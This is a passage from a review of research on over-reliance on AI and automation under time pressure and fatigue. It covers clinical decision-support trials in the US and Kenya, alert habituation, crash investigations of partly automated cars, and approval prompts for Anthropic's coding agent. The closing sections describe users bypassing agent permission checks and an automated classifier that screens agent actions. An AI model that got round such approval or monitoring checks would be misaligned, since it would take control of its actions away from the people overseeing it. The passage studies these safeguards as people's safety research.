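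Physicians who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, P = 0.016). This is encouraging because few designs have improved professionals' decisions in a randomised trial. The interval is wide, so the true benefit could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. The score covers reasoning and next steps as well as the final diagnosis, so the gain does not mean 7.6 more correct diagnoses per 100 cases.

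In the group's first trial, errors in half the recommendations lowered scores by 14 points. A gain of 7.6 points would offset about half of that loss, but the comparison is rough because the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

The trial can't show which part of the nudge helped, because physicians received both or neither. The accuracy statement might have made them more careful with every recommendation, while the light might have helped them choose which ones to question. Researchers could find out by adding a group that sees only the statement and another that sees only the light. This matters to hospitals because a fixed statement costs almost nothing, while the light requires three models to rate every recommendation.

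### Results for right and wrong advice

The 7.6-point gain also combines vignettes with right and wrong recommendations. The trial's abstract doesn't report them separately, so it doesn't show whether the nudge reduced over-reliance without increasing under-reliance. The registration includes a plan to compare the nudge's effect across the colours of the light, which would partly answer this.

The three hypothetical scenarios below would produce the same average gain in the trial, where half the recommendations were wrong. The last column shows what each would produce with an AI that is wrong in one case out of ten.

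| Change in score with right advice | Change in score with wrong advice | Average change in the trial | Average change if 10% of advice were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4.0 | +11.2 | +7.6 | +4.7 |
| 0 | +15.2 | +7.6 | +1.5 |
| −4.0 | +19.2 | +7.6 | −1.7 |

If the nudge made physicians slightly too sceptical of correct advice, it could lower their average score in ordinary use even if the trial showed a benefit. If it also reassured them when the advice was correct, the benefit would hold up much better in ordinary use.

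### When the checking models share the error

GPT-5.1 was the source of the advice and one of the three models that rated it. The researchers had planted the errors in this trial, so GPT-5.1 would not necessarily have made them itself and had a better chance of recognising them. A model is ordinarily a poor judge of its own advice, since it may well repeat a mistake when rating the answer.

The light may therefore work less well on mistakes a language model makes on its own. Adding models from other companies should catch some of these, but the models may have been trained on much of the same medical literature. Suppose a patient has a rare disease that looks like a common one, and all three models favour the common one with ratings of 97, 96 and 95. The light would be orange, or green if all three were certain. If it were green, a physician who had doubted ChatGPT's answer might accept it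 because two other models appear to agree.

The quiz tournament described earlier is some evidence of this danger, since players were more likely to give up a right answer when two AI systems made the same mistake. Before using such a light, a hospital could collect ChatGPT's natural errors and count how many turn it red, because the result for planted errors could be much too optimistic.

The trial offers little evidence on strain. According to the registration, physicians were to have a supervised session of about 75 minutes, averaging 12.5 minutes per vignette as in the first trial, and no comparison was planned between rushed and unhurried physicians. A tired physician could still notice a red light at a glance, but working out what is wrong with the recommendation would take more effort, and the light does not show where to look.

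### Step-by-step reasoning and lists of diagnoses

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of presenting GPT-4's diagnoses to 101 radiologists in the United States, who had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and one or two scans.

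One group worked without AI. The other groups saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 generated each format separately, so its accuracy differed between formats. Where the table shows a range, the two numbers are the rates for cases with right and wrong explanations.

| | Plain answer | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
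|---|---|---|---|
| AI's first or only diagnosis was right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Followed a right diagnosis | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |
| Gain in accuracy over radiologists without AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning rejected wrong advice far more often than those who saw a list, but no more often than those who saw a plain answer. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage over a plain answer because GPT-4 was right more often and radiologists were somewhat more willing to follow it when it was right.

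Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for differences in GPT-4's accuracy and still found that step-by-step reasoning worked best. But the advantage was no longer significant when they looked only at cases where the three formats were all correct or all wrong. That restriction also removed the cases where the format could make the most difference. The evidence that lists are risky is stronger than the evidence that reasoning helps radiologists catch errors.

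Lists performed badly even though they gave radiologists more to choose from. GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong in 7 of the 20 cases, but in 3 of these the right diagnosis was lower on the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses can look complete and discourage doctors from thinking of others. This could explain errors in the cases where the right diagnosis was missing from the list, but not why radiologists so often chose the first item when it was wrong. They may have treated the order as a confidence score.

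The over-reliance rates are based on few cases, since GPT-4 made only four errors with step-by-step reasoning and five with plain answers. The errors in the two formats also occurred in different cases, and some may have been easier to catch.

Radiologists had to spend at least ten seconds on each case but had no time limit. The researchers randomised the order of cases partly to limit bias from fatigue, so they did not measure its effect. Step-by-step explanations averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for plain answers. A radiologist with a full worklist might skip to the conclusion and lose whatever benefit the reasoning offers.

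Spitzer and colleagues also cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a first hypothesis, but helped little afterwards. Designs that require doctors to answer before seeing the AI's advice may therefore make them less open to correct suggestions as well as wrong ones.

### Heat maps and confidence labels

Visual explanations have had mixed results. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026) describes a study, led by Pesapane, that gave six breast radiologists some deliberately manipulated AI output. The two least experienced radiologists showed automation bias in 41.7 per cent of manipulated cases, and adding heat maps lowered this to 20.0 per cent. For the two most experienced, the rate fell from 30.0 per cent to about one in six. With only two radiologists in each experience group, the differences between groups could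 reflect individual habits.

Explanations helped much less in a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, clinicians' accuracy was 61.7 per cent with systematically biased AI predictions and 63.9 per cent when the predictions came with explanations, not a significant improvement.

Confidence labels can also change trust without clearly improving decisions. In *Calibrating trust in AI-assisted pituitary surgery*, 70 clinicians began an online exercise outlining the sella, the hollow in the skull that holds the pituitary gland, on video clips. They worked alone first and could then use an AI's outline. Half also saw confidence labels and information about the model. When the AI performed worst, this group's median trust rating was 3.00 out of 7, compared with 3.67 for the others.

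The two groups' outlines did not differ significantly in accuracy on the AI's best or worst clips. However, the group with labels produced more consistent outlines when the AI was inaccurate, which could matter in surgery if it means fewer dangerous outliers. The researchers added the labels and the information together, so their effects are hard to separate, as in Qazi's nudge trial. The exercise was also online, without the live operation that would compete for a surgeon's attention.

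### What vignettes leave out

A vignette gives the doctor the facts of a case. On a ward, the doctor has to gather those facts, and a wrong suggestion can influence which questions they ask and which tests they order. If the AI suggests a chest infection, a doctor may never ask about the leg pain that points to a blood clot. A vignette that already mentions the leg pain can't capture this effect. Vignettes also leave out chances to recover from a mistake, such as an unexpectedly normal test result or a colleague who disagrees.

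As in the simulator experiments, the AI's errors were also far more common than they should be in real use, which may have made doctors more cautious. Sánchez treats findings from simulated reading experiments as signals that need further testing, and concludes that the evidence does not establish how large the harm from relying on AI is or how long it lasts.

The main gap in the physician trials is that they did not compare designs with and without strain. They therefore did not test a plausible prediction by Rohan Khera and colleagues, who wrote in an editorial on Jabbour's study that the usual time pressures on clinicians would make errors from automation bias worse. There is little direct evidence of how strain affects medical professionals' reliance on advice, apart from the pathology experiment with a countdown and the prescribing experiment with interruptions, each of which used only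 one kind of AI display.

Doctors in a vignette study face no legal consequences. In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, Bettelheim (2026) reported that researchers had found that doctors who disagree with AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A doctor short of time may therefore have two reasons to accept a doubtful recommendation, because rejecting it takes more work and could be harder to defend. Case-by-case warnings might ease this pressure by giving the doctor a documented reason to disagree, but disagreeing could become even harder in cases without a warning.

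## Field studies and accident investigations

Doctors on a real shift can choose never to look at AI advice, an option that most experiments rule out. In 2026, *Nature Medicine* published an evaluation of SHAKED, an assistant built on several language models, in a busy emergency department. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the evaluation covered 1,138 patients over four weeks in two parallel units, only one of which had the assistant. Doctors' use of it fell from 68 to 30 per cent over the study. The odds that a doctor would open it fell by 28 per cent with each further hour on shift (95 per cent confidence interval 17 to 38).

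At the reported rate, a doctor who opens the assistant for 60 per cent of patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 29 per cent after four hours and about 10 per cent after eight.

The decline over four weeks may have little to do with strain, since people often lose interest in a new tool. The decline within a shift is more consistent with strain, and Yesil attributes it to fatigue. But doctors were not randomly assigned to hours, and later hours may also bring bigger crowds or more patients whom a colleague has already assessed. Doctors had about three times the odds of using the assistant for radiology consultations, which suggests they still opened it where they expected it to help most.

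This complicates the usual account, in which people under strain rely more on automation. In most of the experiments, accepting the advice was easiest because it was already on the screen, but SHAKED's advice took some effort to get, so it was easier to go without. Strain may push people towards whatever takes no extra effort, which depends on the design. Showing advice only on request was one of the forcing functions that lowered over-reliance in the meal experiment, but in an emergency department it could mean that hardly anyone sees the advice by the end of a shift.

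Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, so the doctors were mostly passing up sound advice. There is no sign that this harmed patients, who stayed 4.9 hours in both units. The evaluation also provides almost no evidence about over-reliance, because doctors probably saw very few wrong suggestions. If half the patients were in the unit with the assistant and doctors opened it for half of those, an error rate of 1 in 100 would have produced about three. The comparison unit had no assistant, so the results can't show whether doctors would have kept using one that displayed its advice automatically.

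Evidence from working emergency departments is scarce in general. In *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues (2026) found that only 8 of 20 evaluations tested a system live or prospectively. Seven relied entirely on past records, which cannot show how a doctor would have responded to the system.

### Asking for advice in Kenyan clinics

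Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. The first version of Penda's assistant, AI Consult, also gave advice only when clinicians clicked a button in the patient's record. Yet *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians' use of it rose from 4 per cent of visits to 47 per cent over eight months in 2024.

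Clinicians said that they had received several training sessions and support from colleagues, and that their early scepticism had faded. Penda had added a one-paragraph summary after clinicians complained that the full answers were too long for a busy clinic, and 61 per cent of all requests were for this version.

Use of an optional tool can therefore rise over several months, at least when managers try to increase it. Obong'o and colleagues did not analyse use by hour of the shift, so tired clinicians at Penda may still have asked for advice less often than fresh ones. The researchers learned from interviews that some clinicians asked only about complex or ambiguous cases, and that others didn't ask when they felt confident. A clinician who is confident but wrong has no reason to click the button, so the researchers recommend looking for alternatives to advice on request.

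### Alerts graded by severity

Penda introduced a second version in January 2025 that runs in the background. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how it works. When a clinician finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines, a language model reviews everything entered so far and returns one of three colours:

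- **Green** means that the model has no concerns. The clinician sees a tick.
- **Yellow** means moderate concerns. A bell appears, and the clinician can choose whether to read the advice.
- **Red** means a safety-critical problem. A pop-up appears, and the clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing, but can leave the plan unchanged.

This is in effect an answer-first design, because the model comments on decisions that the clinician has already entered. It avoids the extra work that is the main drawback of such designs under strain, since clinicians have to write the record anyway.

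Penda had trouble deciding when to interrupt clinicians. In early tests, red alerts appeared too often for incomplete patient histories, and acting on all of them would have required far more documentation than was practical. Penda set a more lenient threshold for histories but kept red alerts for missing vital signs. One fault created a cycle in which acknowledging one alert set off another.

The timing of the check also mattered. Penda first considered running it when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Penda added the green tick late. Before that, clinicians had waited in case a yellow or red alert was coming.

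Korom and colleagues asked physicians to rate a sample of visits without telling them which clinicians had the assistant. The table shows how often the physicians found a clinically meaningful error, grouped by the last colour the model gave. It includes visits in which the model ran silently and the clinician saw no colours.

| Part of the visit | Errors when the last colour was red | Yellow | Green |
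|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

The colours separated riskier cases from safer ones for everything except tests, where they carried no useful information. But physicians judged that a third of the treatment plans with a green tick still contained an error, so a hurried clinician who takes green to mean there are no errors will miss many problems. These error rates are uncertain because pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error.

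### What changed uptake

Penda randomly assigned clinicians within each clinic to work with or without the assistant. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits handled by the 57 clinicians who had it and the 49 who did not. Staff from Penda and OpenAI carried out the study. OpenAI funded it and makes the model the assistant uses.

The main measure of uptake was the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. At first this was 35 to 40 per cent in both groups, even though the clinicians without the assistant never saw the alerts. Requiring people to acknowledge a warning had evidently done little to change what they did. But this wasn't a fair test of the pop-ups, because in the early weeks the system was slow and didn't reliably display red alerts.

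Penda then made the assistant faster and began a campaign. Respected colleagues in each clinic coached the others, managers presented real cases in which an alert had improved care, and each clinician learned how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with everyone else's. Their ranking surprised many of them. The rate of unresolved alerts fell to 20 per cent among clinicians with the assistant and stayed at about 40 per cent among the rest.

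The benefit to patients' care also grew. In the first month, clinicians with the assistant made 4 per cent fewer treatment errors and 6 per cent fewer diagnostic errors than those without it, but neither difference was significant. After the campaign began, the reductions were 13 and 16 per cent, both significant. Penda changed the software and the coaching at about the same time, so the study can't separate their effects. The campaign also didn't hold everyone's attention. The share of alerts left unresolved began to rise again towards the end among the clinicians who had left the most.

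An employer who copies this campaign should be careful about measuring the rate of unresolved alerts. That rate reflects agreement with the AI, so a clinician can improve it by following a wrong alert. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. A tired colleague under pressure to lower the rate might switch that patient to tablets.

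The extra checking also took time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the assistant and 13.0 without it. Over 20 patients, that difference would add more than an hour to a shift, although visits may have been longer partly because clinicians stopped to correct errors.

### Sound alerts that clinicians did not follow

A later trial tested the assistant without special incentives. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients with the assistant and 2.0 per cent without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of treatment failure were somewhat lower with the assistant, but not significantly (odds ratio 0.77, 95 per cent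 confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the model's red alerts and how clinicians responded.

| Panel's rating of the alert | Alerts | Clinician's response | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 918 | Followed fully | 195 |
| Neutral | 40 | Followed partly | 573 |
| Somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 42 | Not followed | 232 |

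These totals set bounds on under-reliance. Even if clinicians rejected all 82 alerts that were neutral or worse, they must also have rejected at least 150 sound ones. They therefore ignored between 16 and 25 per cent of the sound alerts, and did not fully follow at least 79 per cent. The panel considered only 28 per cent of the clinicians' responses justified, though partial compliance can be sensible, for instance when a clinic doesn't stock the recommended drug.

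At Penda, the larger problem was sound advice that had no effect. This fits the idea that people tend to choose whatever takes the least effort, since dismissing an alert lets a clinician keep the existing plan. The totals can't show how often clinicians followed the 42 poor alerts.

The trial offers limited evidence on working conditions. The assistant's effect on treatment failure did not clearly differ between day and night or between weekdays and weekends. But the trial recorded only 196 treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a difference, and a night shift in a quiet clinic may be less of a strain than a busy weekday morning.

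### Medication alerts and habituation

Penda worried about thresholds because clinicians elsewhere dismiss most of the alerts they see. The review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* gives a median override rate of 87 per cent for drug interaction warnings, with a range of 49 to 96 per cent across health systems. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* also cites override rates above 90 per cent, and describes how repeated false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians dismiss the alerts that matter along with the rest. This is habituation, in which people respond less to a signal the more often they encounter it.

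High override rates are weak evidence of habituation on their own, because most of the alerts may deserve to be overridden. At one large medical centre in the review, each admission set off an average of 48 alerts, 92 per cent of them clinically insignificant. A doctor who overrode those 44 and acted on the other 4 would have an override rate of 92 per cent without making a mistake. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* makes the same point and lists duplicate messages and known exceptions among the good reasons for an override.

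A study of nurses in British hospitals, cited in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, found that those who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them than those who received fewer than 10, and said they had become less vigilant. The study compared different nurses at one point in time, so those with more alerts may also have had sicker patients or more poor-quality alerts. It also relied partly on self-reports.

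*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined warnings that a patient's genes made a common type of painkiller risky. Each additional alert raised the likelihood of an override. This may reflect habituation, but some overrides may also have been reasonable, because the software repeated its warning when a patient renewed a prescription. A doctor whose patient has taken the drug for months without trouble has a good reason to ignore the warning. Clinicians were more likely to accept an alert after a long gap between prescriptions, particularly one of more than 409 days. The paper suggests letting them silence a repeated alert for a year.

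To isolate habituation, researchers would have to show clinicians equally useful alerts at different frequencies and test whether they accept a smaller share when alerts are more frequent. Removing poor alerts makes sense whether clinicians dismiss alerts because of habituation or because the alerts are poor. The medical centre with 48 alerts per admission redesigned its system to show 75 per cent fewer, and clinicians accepted the remaining alerts more readily.

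### Attention reminders in partly automated cars

Ignoring the road in a partly automated car leaves the automation in control, whereas a clinician who ignores an alert carries on with their own plan. Partial automation steers and controls speed, but the driver has to watch for hazards and take over when the system fails. If the car keeps driving towards a stationary vehicle that its sensors haven't recognised, a driver who doesn't notice makes an omission error.

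Drivers face a different kind of strain from doctors in an emergency department, in that drivers often have too little to do. Young and Stanton proposed that this may itself reduce their attention. Carmakers try to counter this with reminders that appear when a driver seems inattentive. Some systems check for slight turns of the wheel by the driver's hands, while others use a camera to track where the driver is looking.

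Both methods measure something easier to detect than attention. *Tesla Autopilot under US Dept of Transportation scrutiny* (2022) quotes US regulators' 2022 findings on a group of crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot, the company's partial automation, hit vehicles at emergency scenes. In the crashes with video, drivers could have seen the scene for an average of 8 seconds before impact. In the eleven crashes with more detailed data, all the drivers had their hands on the wheel, but none took evasive action between 5 and 2 seconds before the collision. Most had apparently complied with the car's reminders.

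### A monitoring system that drivers could satisfy

Driver-monitoring cameras should do better than steering sensors, but they have a similar weakness. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious transport accidents in the United States and recommends changes. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes in 2024 that killed three people. In both, a Ford using its hands-free BlueCruise system hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 miles per hour, and neither the driver nor the car braked.

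BlueCruise gave an alert once a driver had looked away from the road continuously for 5 seconds. In the crash in San Antonio, the camera recorded where the driver looked in the last 5 seconds:

| Where the driver looked, in order | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Console screen | 1.4 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Console screen | 1.6 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Console screen | 1.0 |
| Road | 0.2 |

Each glance at the road restarted the 5-second count, so the system treated the driver as attentive. A driver could look at the console for 4.8 seconds, glance at the road for 0.4 seconds and repeat this indefinitely without an alert, while watching the road less than 8 per cent of the time.

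The driver received two alerts, 29 and 8 seconds before impact. Over the final 30 seconds, the driver looked away from the road for a total of 14 to 20 seconds. The alerts therefore prompted brief glances at the road, but these were too short for the driver to recognise the stationary car as a hazard.

In the Philadelphia crash, the system recorded the driver as looking through the windscreen for the last 5 seconds. An image showed the driver holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another person in the same position in a similar car and found that the camera consistently classified looking at a phone there as looking at the road. Over-reliance was one of several likely causes. The driver had also drunk alcohol, may have used cannabis, and was travelling about 27 miles per hour over the limit in a work zone.

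The cars' limits made the drivers' inattention more dangerous. Above 65 miles per hour, the adaptive cruise control did not slow down for vehicles that its sensors had never detected moving. Ford designed it this way to prevent sudden braking for signs and bridges. In the owner's manual, Ford told drivers to keep watching the road but did not mention this limit. A driver whose car had slowed behind moving traffic hundreds of times had good evidence that it could do so, but no evidence of how it would respond to stationary vehicles. In Lee and See's terms, the driver's trust would lack specificity.

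### What the investigators recommended

The NTSB asked Ford to make BlueCruise add up short glances away from the road over a longer period, detect whether the driver is looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it, and time its alerts to minimize how long the driver looks away. It also recommended that automatic emergency braking always be on when BlueCruise is in use, and that the car hold drivers closer to the speed limit. The last two changes would reduce the harm from inattention without requiring anything more of the driver.

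Shepardson reported for Reuters that Ford would give the recommendations "serious consideration" and had pointed out that one of the drivers was impaired by alcohol. The national road safety regulator had three pending investigations of BlueCruise.

A system that adds up short glances would probably have alerted the San Antonio driver earlier. It would also alert other drivers more often, including those who repeatedly glance at their mirrors or a junction sign, if the software misreads those glances. A crash investigation cannot show whether drivers would respond to these alerts or get used to them and stop responding.

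How well alerts work may depend on why drivers stop paying attention. The NTSB distinguishes unintentional disengagement, such as mind-wandering, from deliberate misuse. In a crash in Mountain View, California, the driver was playing a game on a phone while the car steered. An alert may be enough to bring back a driver whose mind has wandered, but a driver who wants to play a game has reason to learn how little attention will keep the alerts from going off.

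Studies of ordinary driving give some support to the NTSB's view that the automation contributes to distraction. In research the NTSB cites, drivers handle phones and in-car screens more with partial automation on than when driving manually, and their longest glances away from the road are longer. These comparisons don't show how drivers' behavior changes as they get used to reminders. Drivers also choose when to switch the automation on, and may do so on easy stretches where looking away seems safer.

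### The Tesla recall

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Tesla's Autopilot was in use. It found a trend of avoidable crashes involving hazards that an attentive driver would have seen. When it closed the investigation, NHTSA described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

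Tesla recalled its cars with Autopilot in December 2023 and changed them through a software update. The update had five parts:

- an optional way of switching Autopilot on that makes it clearer when automatic steering has stopped
- stricter attention requirements near traffic lights and stop signs away from motorways
- closer monitoring just after the driver switches Autopilot on
- a one-week suspension from Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings
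- larger warnings, higher on the screen, in two of the models

Unlike a reminder alone, the suspension gives a driver something to lose by ignoring reminders. In the cost-benefit account, it adds a penalty for inattention even when nothing goes wrong on the road.

Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate for the roughly two million cars involved. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) notes that owners had to opt in to part of the update and could easily reverse it. Its *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, adds that drivers could change this setting while driving. In preliminary tests with the cabin camera obscured, the agency's engineers found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of the closer monitoring since introducing it.

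By then, NHTSA had identified 20 crashes involving updated cars. In 9 of them, the car hit something in its path, the type of crash most likely to involve a driver who wasn't watching. In 6, the car lost grip on a slippery road, and in 5, the driver had unintentionally switched off the automatic steering while the cruise control stayed on.

The update didn't prevent every failure, but it's impossible to tell from these crashes alone whether it prevented some. Investigators start from collisions, so their records leave out drivers who responded to a reminder and braked in time. Nobody can say whether 20 crashes is more or fewer than expected without knowing how far people drove with the update.

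NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for the weekly distance driven on Autopilot by cars with and without the update, and the number of hands-on-wheel warnings in each group. Crash rates per mile would come much closer to measuring the effect of the reminders, though owners who install updates promptly may drive differently from other owners. The warning counts would be harder to interpret, because fewer warnings could mean that drivers were watching the road more or had learned what the system would accept.

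## What practitioners report and what developers and regulators advise

To learn why people welcome or resent a safeguard, researchers usually have to ask them. For *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026), Darla, Miltz and colleagues surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, most of them in intensive care or emergency medicine, and interviewed 11.

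### What clinicians ask for

Three-quarters of the clinicians said they would trust AI recommendations for a stable ward patient, compared with 47 per cent for a deteriorating patient and 44 per cent for a critically ill one. Darla and colleagues attribute the drop to a belief that sicker patients need more human judgment. This lower trust may not lead clinicians to check AI advice more closely in an emergency, because people short of time may rely on advice they don't trust.

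Darla and colleagues suggest testing a gradual introduction of AI that starts with less sick patients, for whom clinicians trust it most. This would be cautious, but a hospital would learn little from the early stages about how staff use the advice under strain.

On a five-point scale, clinicians rated avoiding disruption to their work (4.47) about as highly as good outcomes for patients (4.35). One nurse warned that people will avoid a tool that makes them click more. A forcing function disrupts work on purpose, so a hospital that introduces one should expect complaints even if it prevents errors.

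Of the 22 clinicians who had used AI at work, 12 named insufficient training as a barrier. Interviewees wanted colleagues to teach them in person, much as Penda's coaches did in Nairobi, and most rejected online courses.

The interviewees also compared three pairs of mock alerts about switching certain infected patients to a different intravenous fluid. Ten of the 11 preferred an opt-in alert, which they could review when they chose. Seven preferred a full explanation with a link to the supporting study, and two others wanted a short message with a link. Eight preferred wording that did not mention AI.

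These choices are weak grounds for a design decision. Each pair of alerts differed in several ways, everyone saw the pairs in the same order, and some of the researchers also worked on the trial that the alerts came from.

### How the preferences compare with experimental results

An opt-in alert is a kind of advice on request, which lowered over-reliance in the meal experiment. But emergency doctors opened SHAKED less as their shifts went on, so opt-in alerts may leave tired clinicians without help.

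Kim and colleagues found that sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, although most participants never opened a link. One of the Emory nurses wanted a short message first and the studies for "when I actually have time", so busy clinicians might not open the links either. A linked trial supports only the general claim that some patients do better on a different fluid, so the clinician still has to check whether the software has put this patient in the right group.

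Leaving out the word "AI" could make recommendations harder to check, because a clinician who doesn't know that a recommendation came from an AI can't use what they have learned about its mistakes. Some interviewees, however, were tired of the term, and one thought that seeing it on every recommendation could reduce trust.

### Why self-reports cannot measure over-reliance

In the survey, 79 per cent of clinicians agreed that over-reliance on AI poses risks to patients. The question was about AI in general, so their answers don't show how many had followed wrong advice themselves. A physician who raised automation bias in an interview likewise described it as something other people do.

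Even asking practitioners directly about over-reliance would not solve the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues say over-reliance is typically unintentional. Someone who accepts a wrong recommendation usually believes it is right, so they can't report it as a mistake unless they find out later. People are also poor judges of their own checking. In the hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, a warning about errors made people rate their decisions more highly without significantly improving those decisions.

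Incident reports have a similar gap, because nobody reports a piece of wrong advice that was accepted without anyone noticing the error. Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models to look for over-reliance in 1,339 reported AI incidents and found that the number of such cases had grown as AI spread.

Surveys are better suited to finding out whether people would use a design, what they find burdensome and why they might work around it. Hospitals also need to know this, because a safeguard has no effect if staff switch it off.

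### Microsoft's advice to designers

In 2024, Microsoft researchers Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu drew on about 50 papers to advise designers of generative AI. Their paper, *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, recommends explaining a system's limits, helping users verify its answers, expressing uncertainty and prompting users to think. The evidence they cite includes experiments led by Saunders, Goyal, Si, Spatharioti, Vasconcelos, Kim and Danry.

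| Advice | Result cited in support | Drawback or conflicting result |
|---|---|---|
| Have the model criticise its own answer | People found 50% more mistakes in AI-written summaries | Users may think less of the output, and models can misjudge their own answers |
| Add background facts from outside the model | Agreement with wrong answers was 47%, compared with 61% without them | People became more confident even when the background was wrong |
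| Give reasons for and against a claim | Accuracy rose by about 20% where a one-sided explanation was wrong | People also found contradictory or invented explanations convincing |
| Highlight words the model was unsure of | Accuracy more than doubled in a task about choosing cars | The same method did not help programmers |
| Highlight code that probably needs editing | Programmers worked faster and produced better code | The result covers only one kind of task |
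| Write "I'm not sure, but…" | Over-reliance fell but did not disappear | Tasks took longer, and users had less confidence in the system |
| Put a question beside the answer | People got better at spotting faulty reasoning | Questions add work for users who may not have time |

Passi and colleagues don't describe any test of this advice under time pressure, fatigue or a second task. They warn that users may lack time for reflective questions, and that adding every recommended feature at once could backfire by increasing cognitive load. These cautions are sensible, but a designer can't use them to decide which feature to keep for a busy user.

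As a rough guide, the cost-benefit account suggests that background facts should remain more useful under strain than questions, provided the facts are correct. A fact that contradicts the AI's answer makes an error easier to spot. For example, a user told that Johnny Cash is an accomplished Canadian singer needs only a second to read that Cash was American. A question such as "In what situations might this be false?" leaves the user to find the error.

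Some of the advice also looks weaker after later experiments. Villavicencio and colleagues found that shading uncertain words made people agree more with a medical chatbot, whether it was right or wrong. Passi and colleagues themselves noted that a model's stated confidence is often a poor guide to whether it is right, so wording such as "I'm not sure" can help only if the model uses it when its answer is likely to be wrong.

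They also favour Fok and Weld's "strategy-graded" measure of reliance. Under this measure, following an AI is appropriate whenever the AI was expected to do better than the user, even if its answer turns out to be wrong. This is fairer to the user, but a hospital still needs to count the errors that users miss.

### Approval prompts that people stop reading

An AI agent acts for the user, for instance by editing files or running commands, so a mistake can do damage before anyone reads the agent's output. Developers have commonly guarded against this with approval prompts, where the agent proposes an action and waits for the user to allow it. These prompts are a forcing function that a user may see hundreds of times a day.

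In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93 per cent of these prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) put the figure at 97 per cent. By contrast, users rejected 39 per cent of the whole plans that Claude presented. This is not a rate of errors caught, because users may have rejected many plans simply because they wanted something different. Still, it suggests that people engage more with a plan than with a single command.

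As with overridden medication alerts, a high approval rate is weak evidence of over-reliance unless researchers know which commands deserved to be blocked.

Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Only 143, or 13.6 per cent, blocked the command. The resulting over-reliance rate of 86 per cent is extremely high for a check whose only purpose is to stop dangerous actions.

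The testers blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This fits habituation and is some of the most direct evidence that a forcing step loses its effect with repetition. Fatigue could also explain the drop, and testers who clicked through prompts quickly may have been more likely to reach 50. The testers also had no code of their own to lose in the test environment, so developers at work might catch more.

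Real users can also turn the prompts off, which the testers' results don't capture. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. A forcing function that looks effective in an experiment may do nothing in a product if annoyed users can remove it.

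### Giving the approval step to another AI

In *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic introduced an alternative in which an automated classifier reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as too risky. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend this default to most Claude apps.

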